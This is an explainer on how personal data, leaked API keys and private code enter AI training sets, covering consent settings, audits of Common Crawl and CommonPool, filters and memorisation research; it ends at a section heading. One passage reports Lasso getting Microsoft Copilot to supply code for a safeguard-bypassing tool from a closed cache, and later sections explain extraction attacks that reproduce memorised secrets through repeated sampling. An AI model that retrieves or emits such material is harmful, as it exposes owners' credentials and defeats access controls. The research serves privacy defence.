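# Private data and user code in AI training sets: how they get in, and how consent and opt-outs work

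## How private material can reach a training set

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns from examples. Its developers gather a very large collection of writing and computer code, called the training corpus, and run a program over it that adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that European law requires, puts the text in that model's corpus at more than ten trillion tokens, which are short chunks of text, often only a few characters long. Nobody can read that much before training starts, so a home address, a private email or a company's unpublished source code can end up in a corpus by accident. People disagree about how often this happens, who agreed to it and what anyone can do about it afterwards.

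### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train a model in two broad steps, using different data for each. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of content until it can predict the likely next word, according to Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*. Much of that content comes from crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages, follow their links and save copies. Anthropic runs one called ClaudeBot, and OpenAI runs one called GPTBot. Both companies also use Common Crawl, a free public archive of crawled pages.

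Post-training turns this text predictor into a useful assistant. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or they rate the answers it produces. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring system rewards the better ones, and training adjusts the parameters to favor those. Records of real conversations are valuable in post-training because they show what users ask for.

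In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text itself. In reinforcement learning, a user's prompt usually serves as a question, and the score applies to the model's answer. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a model for programming, is unusually exact about this use of prompts. Microsoft used prompts and their surrounding context from users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, as inputs for reinforcement learning and as training data for an internal model that scores answers. It did not use the logged replies as text to imitate. A password in one of these prompts would have been part of training, but it is much less certain that the model could ever recite it than if the password had been on a crawled page.

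### Repositories, commits and secrets

Many of the disputes are about code, and they depend on how programmers store it. A repository is a project's files together with the record of their past versions. Most programmers keep that record with a free program called Git. To save a version, they make a commit, which is a snapshot of the project with a date, an author and a short message. The sequence of commits is called the git history.

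Git is designed to keep old versions of files, so deleting a file only adds a new commit without it. Anyone with the full repository can still open the file from an earlier commit.

This becomes a problem when the file holds a secret, meaning a password, private key or other credential that gives access to whoever has it. A common kind is the API key, a long string of characters that a program sends to an online service to identify the customer. Programs need these keys to run, so people paste them into code, or keep them in a settings file (often named .env) and commit it by accident.

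Removing a secret from a repository is difficult. In *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, GitHub tells owners to rewrite the history and then track down the remaining copies. The secret may survive in clones (copies on colleagues' computers), forks (copies under other accounts), cached pages and pull requests (proposals to merge changes). If one colleague updates from an old clone and sends the result back, the secret returns for everyone. Rewriting can also make the secret easier to find, because comparing an old clone with the cleaned version shows exactly where it was.

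### The routes in

Crawlers collect pages that a browser can open without logging in. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their crawlers stay out of password-protected pages. This protects private accounts, but it does little for private facts that someone else has posted on an open page. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists breached data reposted on public sites among the material that crawls collect. Crawls also pick up working passwords and keys.

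Training data can also come from public code hosts. Microsoft names GitHub's public repositories as a source and says its code data includes commit histories and pull requests as well as files. Material that an owner has deleted from a public project can therefore still be collected if it remains in the commit history.

A third route is interaction data, which is whatever passes between a user and an AI tool, including prompts, outputs, code snippets, surrounding context and feedback. Companies that give users a choice either use this data only if the user has actively agreed (opt-in) or use it unless the user has actively refused (opt-out). According to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Anthropic trained on conversations from its chatbot site only where users had enabled a setting, until new terms in September 2025 allowed it unless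 they disabled the setting. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the policies of six developers and found that all six trained on users' chats by default and that some offered no opt-out.

Coding agents can send companies more private material. These AI tools read a project's files, run commands and edit the code, usually on the user's own machine. The model runs on a company's servers, so anything it reads must be sent there. Some tools send more than the model reads. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), uploaded whole repositories with their full commit history. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists "anonymized Cursor workflow data", from the AI code editor Cursor, among the training material for the follow-up model, Grok 4.6. The company does not say whether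 "workflow" includes source files.

Some developers already hold the data because they run the platform where people put it. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) names Facebook and Instagram as sources. When Meta began this in Europe, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explained that the plan covered adults' public posts, comments and photos, including everything from past years. Someone who posted a photo in 2012 probably didn't expect it to be used this way. GitHub also runs such a platform. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* says the company does not train on private repository content "at rest", meaning code stored on the service while no tool is processing it. But code that passes through Copilot while someone works in a private repository counts as interaction data, and GitHub may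 use it unless the user is on a business plan or has opted out.

The last route is people handing over material that is not theirs, or not only theirs. Start-ups that close down have begun to sell their internal records to AI companies. beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*, an extract from a Forbes report, describes a marketplace for such firms' code, emails and Slack (workplace chat) archives. Former employees wrote the messages, though the firm may well own the archive. The marketplace's operator says it strips out personally identifiable information first. Contractors also supply material. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a Wired report that OpenAI asked them for real files from past and current jobs, and gave them a tool for removing confidential details. The contractors therefore have to judge what an employer would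 regard as confidential.

### From sending to reproduction

News reports often treat several events as one, though each needs separate proof. For example, evidence that a tool uploaded a user's code doesn't show that a model was trained on it, because uploaded code may never reach a training set. The path to training can be divided into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | What would establish it |
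|---|---|---|
| Sent | The data has left the machine where it was and gone to someone else's | A capture of the network traffic, showing contents and destination |
| Stored | The recipient has kept a copy after handling the request | Inspection of the storage, an admission, or disclosure in court |
| Selected for training | The copy has passed the filters and gone into a dataset meant for training | The dataset itself, or the records of how the company built it |
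| Trained on | A training run has used the data to adjust a model's parameters | Run records linking the dataset to a particular model, or a specific declaration by the developer |
| Memorised | The model can reproduce the passage | Tests that prompt the model and compare its output with the original |
| Reproduced | The model has actually output the passage | The output, matched to the original, with other explanations ruled out |

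Outsiders can capture network traffic, which is good evidence that data was sent. A capture can't show whether the server stored the data or discarded it after answering the request. In the Grok Build case, Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI said it would delete the uploaded data, which is evidence that the company had stored it. The promise doesn't establish whether any of the code had gone into a training dataset.

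Companies store data for many reasons besides training, such as billing, fixing faults and investigating abuse. They usually filter the data they do select for training. Microsoft says it removed identifying information and tool-use traces from the Copilot logs before use. Tool-use traces are records of an agent's actions, and would often include the contents of opened files. Even after finishing a dataset, a company may use it only to test a model, or in a training run that it abandons.

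Outsiders depend mostly on developers' own statements to learn what a model was actually trained on. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its form. The template covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. It does not require the exact mix or a list of individual works, so a summary can show that a developer trained on Copilot prompts but not whether a particular user's prompts were included.

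The answers also need careful reading. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on user interactions with "the AI model". It ticked "Yes" to the next question, about its other products, and named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The first answer presumably means only that nobody outside OpenAI had used that model yet. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries, but none for another 46 models that its researchers thought needed one. It graded OpenAI's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

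A model can't necessarily recite a passage it was trained on, because the passage may have changed its parameters too little. Anthropic says that removing repeated passages before training can make reproduction less likely. Even if a model could recite a passage, it may never receive a prompt that elicits it, or a filter may block the answer.

A model can output what looks like a private document without having trained on it. It may have found the document through a web search, a user may have just pasted it in, or the model may have made the text up. Ha and colleagues asked Meta's model Llama 3.2 for the birthdays, emails and home addresses of 28 public figures and told it not to search. It gave a precise birthday every time, and a consistent email or home address more than half the time. This is good evidence that the model holds settled associations about these people. But a consistent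 address can still be wrong, and a celebrity's birthday appears on so many pages that no one could tell which of them it came from.

Researchers can get around that last problem with a canary, a unique marker that they plant in a single piece of data. If a model later outputs the marker, and didn't get it from search or pasted text, this shows that the data reached the model's training set. If the marker never appears, the data may still have been used, because a model can train on a marker without memorising it.

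### One deleted key

Suppose a developer commits an API key to a private repository on Monday and pushes it to GitHub. On Tuesday she notices, moves the key to a .env file that Git ignores, and commits again. On Friday she opens the project in a coding agent.

The key was sent to GitHub on Monday. Whether it was sent again on Friday depends on what the agent transmits. If the agent transmits only the tracked files it needs, the key is not sent, because the current version of the code no longer contains it. If the agent looks through old commits to find out why something changed, it sends the key along with them. If it opens the .env file, the key is sent despite Tuesday's clean-up. An agent that uploads the whole repository with its history sends the key even if the model never reads it.

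The key is in Monday's commit on GitHub and in every full clone made after that. The agent's provider may have it in a conversation log or an uploaded archive, or may not have it at all, depending on the provider's retention rules and what the agent sent.

Whether the key is selected for training depends on the copy. GitHub says it does not train on the stored copy. If the agent is Copilot on an individual plan and the key was in its context, that copy is interaction data, which GitHub may use unless the developer has opted out. GitHub also says it applies filters meant to catch sensitive data. If she opts out the following week, that stops collection only from then on. If she makes the repository public a year later, Monday's commit becomes public too, and anyone who collects public code can obtain the key without the agent's involvement.

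If the key is still in the dataset after filtering and a training run uses that dataset, the model has trained on the key. Only the company could confirm this, and it might have to search its records to do so. The model might also have memorised the key, though this is unlikely for a random string that occurs only once. To check, someone would have to prompt the model with the surrounding code, in a fresh session with no access to the project, and compare the output with the real key. If the agent prints the key while working in the project, that doesn't prove the model trained on it, because the model may be copying from a file it has just read.

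The developer can protect herself without settling any of this. GitHub advises owners to revoke or replace an exposed secret first. Once the service no longer accepts the old key, every remaining copy is useless, including any that a model has learned. She has no such remedy for the source code around the key, or for a customer's home address in a test file.

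## What counts as private, and how much of it is in public datasets

The developer with the deleted key would probably call her source code, her customer's address and the key "private", but she would mean something different each time. Many disputes about training data go wrong because people confuse these meanings. One side correctly points out that anyone could open the page, while the other correctly points out that its contents were sensitive.

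### Four meanings of "private"

Sometimes "private" means that outsiders have no technical access to something, such as a repository behind a login or a file on a laptop. This kind of privacy doesn't depend on the contents, and the owner can end it by changing one setting.

Information is confidential when someone has a duty not to disclose it. Doctors owe that duty to their patients, and employees usually owe it to their firm under a contract. The duty applies only to particular people, so they can still be bound by it after a leak, even though strangers who find the leaked file are not. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images from the web. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the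 dataset only linked to them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition doesn't depend on secrecy, so it covers a politician's birthday on Wikipedia but not a company's unpublished pricing algorithm. It does cover the programmers' names in the algorithm's commit history.

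People also call information private when they shared it openly but someone else uses it for a different purpose. Someone who posts a résumé on a public website wants employers to read it. She hasn't restricted access, and no reader owes her confidentiality, but she may still object to finding it in a dataset for training image generators. Many complaints about web crawling are of this kind, and they are the hardest to judge.

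### Privacy in public

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, argued that earlier theorists had mostly missed this problem. They divided life into a private realm and a public one and defended privacy only in the first. One of her examples was Lotus Marketplace: Households, a CD-ROM announced in 1990 by the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax, with the names, addresses, marital status, estimated incomes and buying habits of about 120 million people in the United States. The companies canceled it after some 30,000 people wrote to protest, but their executives still insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy. Nissenbaum objected that there was no agreed principle for deciding whether they were right.

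Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) proposes that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting it came from. Her 2011 paper, *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, lists what to look at: the actors (the person the information is about, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the "transmission principles", which are the conditions under which it passes from one actor to another. Patients accept that a doctor may share their records with a specialist, but they would be shocked if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company, because the recipient and the conditions are different.

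New technologies often have no settled norms of their own. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis describes the two steps that the theory of contextual integrity prescribes for them. The analyst first finds an older setting that resembles the new one and asks whether the flow of information would break the older setting's norms. If it would, the flow is suspect, and the analyst then asks whether it serves general moral and political values, or the purposes of the setting, well enough to justify the breach.

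In the résumé example, the older setting is job hunting, where the applicant sends her work history and address to employers so that they can consider her. Copying the résumé into a training set changes both the recipient and the purpose, so the flow is suspect. At the second step, a developer could argue that a useful model benefits everyone, and perhaps that it helps people write résumés. The applicant could answer that the model didn't need her home address. The theory identifies what they should argue about, but I doubt that it settles the argument.

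One objection is that anyone who publishes something accepts that others will reuse it. The philosopher W. A. Parent made an early version of this argument in 1983, when he excluded facts on the public record from his definition of privacy. According to Lee's *W. A. Parent on Privacy*, Parent held that people have privacy as long as nobody else has "undocumented personal knowledge" about them. He called a fact "documented" if it appeared in newspapers, court proceedings or other official documents open to the public. Under this definition, someone who reads about an old arrest in a newspaper archive learns nothing private.

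Parent's list doesn't clearly cover a forum post or a résumé on an image-hosting site, so the objection has to be extended to reach most of the web. The extended objection is that anyone who posts on an open page knows that strangers can read and copy what they post. This is convincing for a blogger who wants as many readers as possible, but much weaker when somebody else did the posting. Hong and colleagues found résumés that gave contact details for the applicant's references and the birth dates of the applicant's children, none of whom had published anything.

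Another reply is that facts scattered over thousands of pages are hard to find and combine, which gives people some protection in practice even though each page is open. Collecting the facts in one place removes that protection. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog (2025) therefore reject the idea that public data is free for the taking, and note that privacy law regularly protects it. The GDPR has no general exemption for public information, but California's privacy act leaves out much of what people have made public themselves.

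Diamantis expects that companies would usually win if judges applied contextual integrity, because the theory leaves so much open to argument and companies can pay for better arguments. His objection is about courts, so it doesn't show that the job applicant is wrong to feel misused. But it is a good reason not to treat "this violates contextual integrity" as a finding of fact.

### A repository that was public by mistake

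In August 2024 a LinkedIn post accused OpenAI of training on private GitHub repositories. Lasso, which sells security products for AI systems, investigated and published the results as *Wayback Copilot* (2025). The repository in the post had once been public, and Microsoft's Bing search engine still listed its pages. When Lasso asked ChatGPT about the repository, ChatGPT made up plausible contents from its name.

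Lasso then found one of its own repositories in Bing. Someone had briefly left it public by mistake. ChatGPT couldn't produce its contents, but Microsoft Copilot (the general chatbot, not the coding assistant GitHub Copilot) could. Copilot appeared to be reading from Bing's cache, the copies of pages saved when Bing's crawler visited them.

To see how common this was, Lasso used a public log of GitHub activity to list organizations' repositories that had been public at any point in 2024. It kept those that now gave a "not found" error and searched Bing for cached pages from them. It recovered material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organizations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. A scan of this material found more than 300 keys and other secrets.

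This method can't support the phrase "entire confidential archives" in Lasso's press release (2025). GitHub gives the same "not found" error for deleted repositories as for private ones, so some owners may have just deleted old projects. Lasso also collected only the pages Bing had cached, which may not make up a whole repository.

Lasso told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024. Microsoft rated it low severity, but by January 2025 it had closed the cache to the public. Copilot could still read the cache. Lasso showed this by getting Copilot to supply the code for a tool that bypasses the safety controls on Microsoft's own AI services. The tool's repository had already disappeared from GitHub, and Microsoft had taken legal action against the group behind it.

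Lasso's findings all involved retrieval, in which Microsoft Copilot looked up a stored copy of a page when a user asked for it. Lasso did not show that any model had trained on the code. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news service, nevertheless summarized the finding as evidence about what GitHub Copilot was trained on, confusing GitHub Copilot with Microsoft Copilot and training with retrieval. The difference matters to an owner who wants the code removed, because Microsoft can stop retrieval by deleting the cached page, but that doesn't change a model already trained on it. A training crawler could have copied the same pages while they were public, and Lasso's method couldn't have detected that.

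Whether the code in this case was private depends on which meaning of the word is used. The repository was inaccessible on GitHub but accessible through Bing. The company's staff still had to keep the code confidential, although a stranger who had copied it while it was open might have had no such duty. Very little of it was personal data, so contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum designed for information about people, doesn't help much. The remaining practical question is how long code should count as published after being carelessly exposed for a few minutes.

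### Chats that users shared with one person

In 2025, search engines listed large numbers of chatbot conversations that users had thought were private. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported more than 370,000 from Grok, xAI's chatbot. They included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. The users had pressed a "share" button, which creates a link they can send to a friend. Grok also made the linked page available to search engines without warning them. Forbes contacted two of the users, and neither knew their chats were public.

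When users created a link to a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI offered them a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note underneath explaining that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. The box was unchecked by default, but Google still listed more than 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal, and OpenAI withdrew the option.

Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, thinks users could easily tick that box by accident. To understand the option, they had to know that a link can be open to anyone who has it but practically impossible to guess, and that a website can choose whether search engines list its pages. Many people also click through any box that stands between them and what they want. Some may have assumed the option didn't include Google, since hardly anyone would want that.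 Meta's AI app used much plainer words, offering to share a conversation "to the public feed so anyone can see it", and people still posted embarrassing chats there without realizing it.

Nobody has published how many conversations Grok and ChatGPT users shared in total, so comparing 370,000 for Grok with 4,500 for ChatGPT can't reliably show how many accidents asking first prevents. The Grok case is clearer because its users had agreed only to create a link. In Nissenbaum's terms, the company opened to everyone a conversation that the sender had meant for one recipient. ChatGPT users did agree, at least formally, and the argument is about whether ticking a box counts as consent when the person didn't understand the question.

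Once a chat is on an open page, a training crawler can collect it like any other page. Neither count shows that this happened.

### A working password on a public page

Website owners sometimes put an API key in a page's code, where any visitor can read it by opening the source. A key is not usually personal data. The owner has often agreed with the company that issued the key to keep it secret, but that agreement doesn't bind anyone else.

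An API key is sensitive only because of what it gives access to, which may be private. A key for Mailchimp, a bulk email service, could let a stranger send messages in a company's name or copy data from its account.

### Counting keys in Common Crawl

Leon (2025), *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes Truffle Security's search for such keys in Common Crawl. The company, which makes a program for finding leaked secrets, scanned the whole December 2024 archive, which holds 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. The program picked out strings that looked like secrets, tried to log in with each one at the service concerned, and counted only those that worked.

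There were 11,908 keys, of 219 different kinds, on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. There were far more pages than keys because 63% of the keys appeared on more than one page. One key for Walk Score, which rates how walkable a neighborhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Nearly 1,500 of the keys were for Mailchimp. One page contained 17 working links for posting messages into a company's Slack channels.

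Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that models memorise a sensitive passage better the more often it appears relative to the size of the training corpus. A key that appears 57,029 times is therefore a greater concern than one that appears once, though the Walk Score key presumably gives access to very little.

Leon gives no error rate. False alarms should be rare, because a string that logs in is a real credential. The number of missed secrets is unknown and could be large. The scan left out keys that owners had already canceled, passwords for systems that Truffle Security couldn't reach, and anything its program didn't recognize. Leon says the archive holds far more strings that look like secrets but failed the check. Truffle Security has a commercial reason to publicize leaked keys, but this method makes the count hard to exaggerate.

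The title exaggerates. Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl, not the data of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have used a different month's archive, or removed many of the keys before training.

### Counting people in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its curators built it from Common Crawl pages saved between 2014 and 2022 and warned that it very likely contained sensitive data. They intended it for academic research, but its license also allows commercial use. People have downloaded it and related datasets more than two million times.

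Because 12.8 billion images are too many to look through, the researchers took a random sample of 12.8 million, or 0.1%, and used software to read any text in the pictures. They then ran keyword searches and Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for detecting personal information, and checked the results by eye. Presidio reported government ID numbers in about 4,100 captions and financial account numbers in about 1,800, but it often mistook random strings of digits for either, so the manual check was necessary.

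| What the researchers looked for | What they confirmed in the 0.1% sample |
|---|---|
| A person's full name with their sexual orientation | 22 |
| A full name with religion | 42 |
| A full name with race or ethnicity | 81 |
| Legible résumés and cover letters of apparently real people | 805 |
| Those they could match to a public online profile | 168 |
| Images from websites certified under US children's privacy rules | 315, of which 14 showed a child's face |

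They also found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licenses, passports and Social Security numbers, but gave no totals for these. Some entries in the table are harmless. Many of the captions that give a religion or race describe celebrities or religious leaders, and most of the images from children's sites contained no personal information.

The résumé figures are the most informative because the researchers reported every step. Their keyword search found 3,770 images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of those, 805 (about 22%) were legible documents about people who weren't obviously invented. The researchers then looked for each person online and matched 168, accepting a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year.

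Since the sample is a thousandth of the dataset, 168 matches suggest about 168,000 in all. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers estimate between 136,000 and 200,000. They consider this a minimum for résumés of all kinds, because their keywords would have missed many documents and some real applicants have no public profile. Their text searches were also mainly in English. Of the 168 résumés, 112 included a physical address, and at least 11 of these were home addresses.

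CommonPool also shows that accessible data can become inaccessible after collection. The dataset is a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked, about a fifth of them because the website refused access. Among the sites from which no images could be downloaded, the most common supplied 0.4% of CommonPool and now shows visitors a login page. If the site added the login after collection, its owner has withdrawn the images, but people who downloaded them earlier still have copies, and the captions are still in the list.

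Text datasets contain similar material even after cleaning. Ha and colleagues examined the English part of C4, a filtered selection of Common Crawl text that developers often use for training. They estimated the presence of birthdays at 0.07%, email addresses at 0.04% and home addresses at 0.03%. These shares are small, but the collection contains 305 gigabytes of text. The percentages don't measure how many of the addresses were current, or how many belonged to people who had published them deliberately.

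### How filters find private material

Dataset builders can run the same kinds of search before training and remove what they find. The simplest method is to search for patterns. An email address has an @ sign between a name and a domain, and many companies start all the keys they issue with the same few letters. Pattern searches are fast enough for billions of pages, but they can't detect a password like "sunshine42", which has no fixed form, or distinguish a shop's contact address from a private person's.

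Another method measures how random a string is by calculating its entropy. If *p* is the fraction of the string made up of a given character, the entropy per character is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the different characters. This is 0 bits for "aaaaaaaa", 2.75 bits for "password", in which only the *s* repeats, and 4 bits for a string of 16 different characters. A filter can flag any long string above a chosen threshold. This catches machine-made keys of unknown format, but it misses passwords that people invent, because they tend to be short and wordlike. It also flags harmless strings that look random, such as Git commit identifiers.

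Trained classifiers take the surrounding text into account. The word "Paris" may be a person or a city, and a model trained on enough labeled examples can usually distinguish the two. BigCode, an open research project, used a classifier on The Stack, its large public dataset of source code. It trained the classifier on files in which people had marked names, email addresses, keys and passwords, then used it to replace such details with placeholders in the data for its StarCoder models. The classifier was noticeably worse at finding keys than email addresses. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* explains that the company now uses a language model to detect ordinary passwords, because its older method produced too many false alarms. The model's assessment is based on where a suspected password appears and how the code uses it.

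Live verification, which Truffle Security used, is the most precise check, but it works only for keys to services that the checker can contact, and it shows only whether a key worked on the day of the test. Personal information has no real equivalent, because no service confirms a home address. The closest is matching résumés to online profiles, which the researchers had to do by hand.

Even a good filter can flag mostly harmless pages when private material is rare. Suppose that one page in a thousand contains a secret, and that a filter catches 90% of those pages but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million pages, 1,000 contain a secret. The filter catches 900 of them and misses 100, and it also flags 9,990 harmless pages, so only about 8% of the flagged pages contain a secret. A security team would find that many false alarms intolerable, but a dataset builder might not mind, since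 removing every flagged page discards only about 1% of the data. The missed pages are the bigger problem for the builder. At the same rates, about 267,000 pages with secrets would remain in a corpus the size of the December 2024 archive.

CommonPool's software blurs every face that a detection program has marked, unless the user turns the blurring off. In the curators' test, the program found about 91% of faces. Hong and colleagues confirmed 139 images with faces while looking for information on sexual orientation, religion and race, and the program had marked no face in 20 of them. They estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces in the whole dataset.

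Better detection wouldn't solve everything, because filters match strings and patterns. They help with personal data and secrets but do very little for confidential material or for things that people shared for another purpose. A leaked strategy memo may contain no names, numbers or keys, and it may read exactly like one that the company published on purpose. Filters also usually can't determine whether the owner of a résumé posted it for employers or someone else copied it from her page.

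### What the laboratories hold

Audits like these require open data, and the leading AI companies don't let outsiders search their training sets. Where a company says it uses Common Crawl, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, it is reasonable to assume that its raw data looks similar. But the companies filter what they collect, so their training sets may be considerably cleaner than the open datasets. They don't publish how many secrets or home addresses their filters miss.

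A laboratory's training data may also contain more private material than the public datasets do. Companies run their own crawlers, buy private collections and, in many cases, train on users' conversations. None of the audits covered prompts or files that coding agents had uploaded, which probably contain more confidential material per page than the open web does. The counts from Common Crawl and CommonPool therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on what a laboratory holds.

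Findings from public datasets affect what an outsider should believe by default about a company's closed corpus. If one page in a thousand contains a working key before filtering, a company that says its corpus has none is claiming an almost perfect filter and ought to show some evidence. It could have people check a random sample by hand and publish the number of secrets and addresses they found, without opening the corpus to outsiders.

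## Memorisation: when a model can reproduce what it was trained on

Anyone who holds a training corpus can see a home address in it, but whether the model's users can get the address too depends on whether the model has memorised it. Models can't recite most of what they were trained on, but they can reproduce some passages, including long ones, almost word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that a model given only the first line of "The Case for Reparations", an essay of about 19,000 tokens by Ta-Nehisi Coates, reproduced the first 68% of the essay with hardly an error.

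### Extractable and discoverable memorisation

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives the two main definitions of memorisation that researchers use. A model has *extractably* memorised a string *x* from its training corpus if someone without access to the corpus can write a prompt that makes the model output *x* exactly. It has *discoverably* memorised *x* if it outputs *x* when given the text that comes just before *x* in the corpus.

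Most published memorisation rates come from the discoverable test, because anyone who holds the corpus can run it automatically on huge numbers of passages. Nasr and colleagues report that, by this test, a model has typically memorised about 1% of its training data when the prompt is around 50 tokens long. Extraction is closer to what an attacker does but harder to measure, because the attacker has to guess what to ask and then work out whether the answer is real training data.

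Each measure finds passages that the other misses. In a sample from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, 5,010 passages were discoverable. An attack that generated several hundred billion tokens recovered 1,799 of them, about 36%, along with 618 that the discoverable test had missed.

If the developer's deleted API key is discoverable, it is a danger mainly if an attacker can supply the code that came before it. An attacker is unlikely to have that code if it is unusual and private, but can easily find it if she copied it from the service's public instructions.

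### Recall, inference and search

A model can also give a correct private detail without having memorised it. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, trained models on invented job applications, each with a "portal number" that the model had to supply. In one version, a simple rule produced the number from other details in the application, and the models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too complicated to learn, they stored each number with the applicant's name. An applicant may be equally unhappy about an inferred number and a memorised one, but the inferred number doesn't show that their application was in the training set.

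A model can also get a correct answer from a search, as Microsoft Copilot did when it retrieved Lasso's code from Bing's cache. A test of memorisation therefore has to rule out search.

The prompt can also give the answer away. If a tester puts a sentence in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, a correct response shows only that the model can follow instructions. The leak can be less obvious, for example when the prompt summarises the passage that the tester hopes to recover.

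### The chance of getting a passage out

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, according to probabilities the model calculates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A 50-token passage comes out 61% of the time if each token has a probability of 0.99, but only 0.5% of the time if each has a probability of 0.9.

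An attacker can try more than once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the chance over many attempts. If one attempt reproduces the passage with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

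1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has probability *p* of reproducing the passage, an attacker needs at least log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *p*) attempts to have probability *P* of extracting it at least once. With *p* = 0.001, a 50% chance takes about 693 attempts, and a 95% chance takes about 2,995. A thousand attempts give only a 63% chance, although the passage appears once in a thousand attempts on average.

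Many published memorisation tests make a single attempt, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Hayes and colleagues show how this can miss a memorised passage. In their example, the most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the output stopped matching the passage and the test recorded a failure. With random sampling, the same model produced the full 50-token passage 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts. Someone seeking a credit card number could keep trying, since there are ways to check which number is real.

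### When a match is evidence

A short match between a model's output and its training corpus is weak evidence of memorisation, because models are good at predicting ordinary language. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, an open model with a public training corpus, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. Half were in the corpus, and half came from entries dated after training ended. Given the beginning of each passage, the model wrote the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.5% of the passages in its corpus and about 1.8% of those it had never seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation therefore came from predicting ordinary language.

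At 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the passages in the corpus and one of the 5,000 other passages. That passage turned out to have been in the training data too.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a widely discussed paper, reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this percentage doesn't measure how much memorised text fine-tuning can reveal. The paper counted matches of only five words, whereas the usual minimum for claiming extraction, according to Cooper, is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pooled 100 attempts at every excerpt, and each prompt included a detailed summary of the excerpt. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, some hundreds of words long, are genuine, and considers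 it very plausible that fine-tuning can reveal huge amounts of memorised text. The objection has practical consequences because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked Cooper about citing the paper.

The 50-token minimum suits prose better than secrets, because length is only a rough guide to how unlikely a match would be without training. A Google API key is much shorter than 37 words (about 50 tokens), but it has 35 unpredictable characters after a fixed opening, so a model would not produce a real one by luck. A correct birth year, however, could easily be a guess.

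Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter definition of extractable memorisation. The model must give the passage a higher probability than it gives comparable text it was not trained on, and the passage must be extractable in a realistic number of attempts. They tested *The Da Vinci Code* on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using a later book by the same author for comparison. The model had memorised 68.5% of the book by the first condition, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The weakest memorised passages had a probability of about 10⁻²¹. Reaching a 95% chance of producing one would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

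A model can therefore hold traces of a document that never appear in its output, so failing to extract the document doesn't show that it was absent from training.

### What makes a model memorise more

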